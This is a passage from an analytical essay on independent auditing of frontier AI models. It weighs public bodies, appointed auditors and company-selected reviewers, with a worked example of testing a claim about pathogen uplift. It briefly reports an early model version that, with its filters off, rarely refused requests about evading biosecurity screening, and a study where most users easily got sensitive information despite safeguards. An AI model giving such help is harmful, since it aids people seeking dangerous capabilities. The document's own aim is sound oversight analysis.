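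OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) makes a similar argument about gpt-oss. Retraining a model to be as dangerous as possible takes infrastructure and expertise that few outsiders have, so OpenAI ran the experiments itself and asked outsiders to review its methods. After METR, one of the reviewers, recommended further checks on ProtocolQA, OpenAI corrected a version that had overestimated performance and retested all the models. It adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations.

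A reviewer can easily miss something that the company never tested, though. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a problem that SecureBio found in its own tests. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests about evading screening, which earlier models had refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a version that refused every request. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault affected a second layer of protection.

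SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after getting access and four days before the release. The case shows the value of outsiders who run tests as well as read reports. The company selected SecureBio, so the case does not show that only publicly appointed auditors find such faults.

Companies will probably have to produce most of the facts, but the auditor should decide which facts to ask for and should reproduce a random sample of them. The industry's position gives outsiders a smaller role. Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes risk assessments by internal teams, which third parties can complement "where appropriate". If the company decides when their involvement is appropriate, it can steer them away from its weakest evidence.

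### Judging, publishing and checking the auditor

Judging the evidence usually takes fewer people than collecting it, but those people have to see everything important. The company also has the most to gain from a lenient auditor at this step, since the verdict may decide whether it can release the model. Auditors under the Digital Services Act often avoided the hardest judgements. Anthropic's public and private accounts of its research speed gave different impressions of similar figures.

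Buck points out that if an assessor bases a rating on its best guess when evidence is missing, companies benefit from hiding embarrassing facts. But if the assessor marks a company down for secrecy, the rating may be wrong. When AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor security rating because Google had disclosed little, some Google DeepMind staff found the project less credible. An auditor could partly avoid these problems by reporting both its best estimate and the worst case that the evidence allows.

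Others can discover a mistaken judgement if someone has kept the raw evidence. Nearly nine months after Hong's team published its trial, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reported on the novices' conversations with the AI models. The models had frequently given wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing that held the novices back. This makes the trial less reassuring about later models, because a better model can improve its advice more easily than it can teach dexterity.

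Who can do this kind of checking depends on what is published. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) treats control over which systems and questions outsiders examine, and what they can disclose, as part of independence. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that publishing the details of tests lets others scrutinise the methods.

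Buck uses "laundering", without meaning it as an insult, for a report whose conclusion depends on facts it does not state. The missing facts are sometimes the company's secrets and sometimes the auditor's, such as its test questions, and in both cases the reader has to trust someone. An auditor has good reason to keep its test questions secret, because they lose their value once developers have seen them, but a company may want secrecy only because a fact is embarrassing.

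The gpt-oss review shows how easily these motives can overlap. OpenAI had to approve METR's post about its work, and asked METR to remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft. The comparison concerned OpenAI's response to the request for clear thresholds. METR says it did not change its conclusions, and drafts may well be confidential, but readers lost evidence on the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI had only partly followed.

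Finally, someone has to check the auditor. The colleges in Gujarat and the inspectors of American accounting firms are good precedents, and both depended on access to the original readings or working papers. Checking only a sample takes much less time than a second audit, and it gives auditors a reason to be careful at every other step.

The table brings the cases together. Entries marked "E" are based on observations from one of the cases, often in industries other than AI, and those marked "A" are based mainly on argument.

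| Step | Public body | Publicly appointed auditor | Academics and civil society, uninvited | Company-selected auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing | Can build hard, secret tests but overlook whole harms (E) | Specialists with less reason to please the company (A) | Find harms that others overlooked (E) | May adopt the company's definitions (E) |
| Collecting | Finds dangerous behaviour quickly if it gets access (E) | Far fewer false readings when assigned by lottery and rechecked (E) | Limited to released models and public records (E) | Ranges from false readings in Gujarat to useful findings in AI (E) |
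| Judging | No client to lose, but exposed to politics (A) | Can be strict if the company cannot replace it (A) | Can judge only what is public (E) | Often avoids hard questions (E) |
| Publishing | Could see the full report and overrule a redaction (A) | Needs a legal right to publish (A) | Free to publish, but some face legal threats (E) | The company may remove important evidence (E) |
| Checking the auditor | Inspections seem to improve financial audits (E) | Colleges exposed false readings (E) | Can criticise published audits (E) | Has a reason to go easy on a fellow supplier (A) |

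The table has the least direct evidence on public bodies and their appointees judging audits, the role in which many proposals rely on them most. The Italian budget auditors offer some indirect support, but nobody has compared the verdicts of publicly appointed and company-selected auditors on the same AI model.

### A claim about pathogens

Suppose a developer claims that its new model gives novices no useful help in making a pathogen. To test the claim, someone has to decide who counts as a novice, what the novices can use without the model, which safe tasks can stand in for dangerous ones, and how much extra success counts as useful help.

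Thurnherr and colleagues discuss two close cases. If a test concerns detailed instructions for advanced weapons and requires both classified information and deep access to the model, they want public bodies to develop it themselves. If a test measures how much a model helps people with unclassified information, they suggest that public bodies fund several outside groups, and perhaps require AI companies to develop tests that others can verify. The developer's claim could involve both kinds of information, so the work can be divided as follows.

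| Step | Who does it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developing | Public body sets the threshold; two appointed groups design the tests | The acceptable risk is a political choice, and the tests need rare expertise |
| Collecting | Appointed laboratory runs the tests; developer supplies models and records; public body rechecks a sample | The laboratory has no product to defend, and the developer has records nobody else has |
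| Judging | Public body, with a second reading by appointed experts who did not run the tests | The public cannot see all the evidence, so it cannot correct a bad verdict |
| Publishing | Public body, after hearing the developer and the laboratory | Some details would help an attacker, while others would only embarrass the developer |
| Checking the auditor | Reviewers from outside the department that runs the public body | The public body should not investigate its own mistakes alone |

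The threshold needs to be set carefully because a trial can easily miss a real effect. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, four of 77 novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of 76 without it. Those numbers are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had expected many more people to succeed, and calculated that with so few successes they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

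A rough calculation suggests that an 80 per cent chance would require about 630 novices, four times as many. The developer should therefore pass only if the trial rules out an increase above the threshold. Passing the developer whenever a trial finds no significant difference would reward small trials. If the threshold were a 1.5-fold increase, Hong's results would neither support nor refute the developer's claim.

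Time is the biggest practical problem. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that such studies can take months to plan and run. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so running a new trial for every model is unrealistic.

The public body could instead commission a large trial once a year, using the strongest model available, and have outsiders run quicker tests on each new model. The yearly trial would show how well the quick tests predict success in a laboratory. Some uncertainty about every new model would remain, and the public body would have to say so in its verdict.

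### Changing one assignment at a time

A developer that designed its own study could choose a small trial with very difficult tasks and truthfully report no significant benefit. Outsiders who could read the design might notice the weakness, but a better trial would take months. An independent judge could reject the study, but that would protect the public only if the developer had to wait for the better trial.

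Designers sometimes have good reasons to change their criteria. Hong and colleagues lowered the standard for one task fivefold after the trial, but they did so before they knew which participants had used AI, and they disclosed the change. If a developer did the same privately after seeing the results, nobody could tell whether it had corrected a technical mistake or hidden an unfavourable result.

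If the developer collected the evidence, a half-hearted effort would be hard to detect. In the data, a novice with little training in using the model can look the same as one the model cannot help. In Hong's trial, 40 per cent of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, even after four hours of training. An outside laboratory might also get less out of a model than a skilled attacker would, but it has no product to protect. Independent rechecks could recover some of what a half-hearted effort misses.

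Uninvited academics would avoid the developer's influence, but they would have to wait for the release and test the model with its safeguards on. Such a test would still be useful, because safeguards can fail. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. But the test would come too late to affect the release.

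Letting the developer judge the evidence would probably do the most damage. OpenAI told METR that it classifies models through "a holistic process", which considers test results, possible attacks and safeguards. That is a reasonable way to assess a complicated danger, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company applied it strictly. A developer could stress that fewer people in Hong's study succeeded with AI than without it, while an independent judge could point out that the results did not rule out a large increase in success.

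If the developer controlled only the publication, it could still report the final success rates and omit the rest. In Hong's trial, the novices with AI did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, which suggests that AI helped them get further even though few finished. The final success rates alone would not show this, and Rodriguez and colleagues could not have done their later analysis without the transcripts.

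The public body also needs someone to check it. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Up to two-thirds of the lab's funding could therefore come from companies whose claims it might judge. Without an outside reviewer, the public would have to trust that the money did not affect the lab's judgments.

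If only one step could be independent, judging would be the best choice for this claim, as long as the judge could see everything and reject a weak test. Independent test design is a close second, because it prevents months of wasted work and needs little access. Collecting evidence is the easiest step to share with the company, provided that someone independent rechecks a sample.

### A routine governance audit

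A developer can reasonably hire a private firm to check whether the right person approved each of its last ten releases. The method is simple, and the evidence is mostly records and a few interviews. If the auditor makes a mistake, another auditor can read the same records a year later and will usually reach a clear answer. Using private firms for this work leaves public auditors free for tests like the one for pathogens.

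The private firm should still keep its working papers and expect occasional inspections. If the company chooses a lenient firm, inspectors can find out by rereading a sample of the approvals, which costs far less than a laboratory trial. Records that the company altered before the audit are harder to detect, so inspectors should sometimes also interview staff.

Letting the company write the criteria would be a bigger mistake than letting it choose the auditor. If the company wrote them, a policy that let the head of a project approve that project's releases could pass every audit. Public rules should therefore set the minimum standard, even if private firms do all the checking.

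A routine audit can also uncover something serious, such as a warning from the pathogen tests that was ignored when approval was given. A private auditor may not realise how serious it is, just as the FAA did not fully understand the 737 MAX's flight-control software. The rules should require private auditors to report any ignored safety warning to the public body, which would then decide how much the warning matters.
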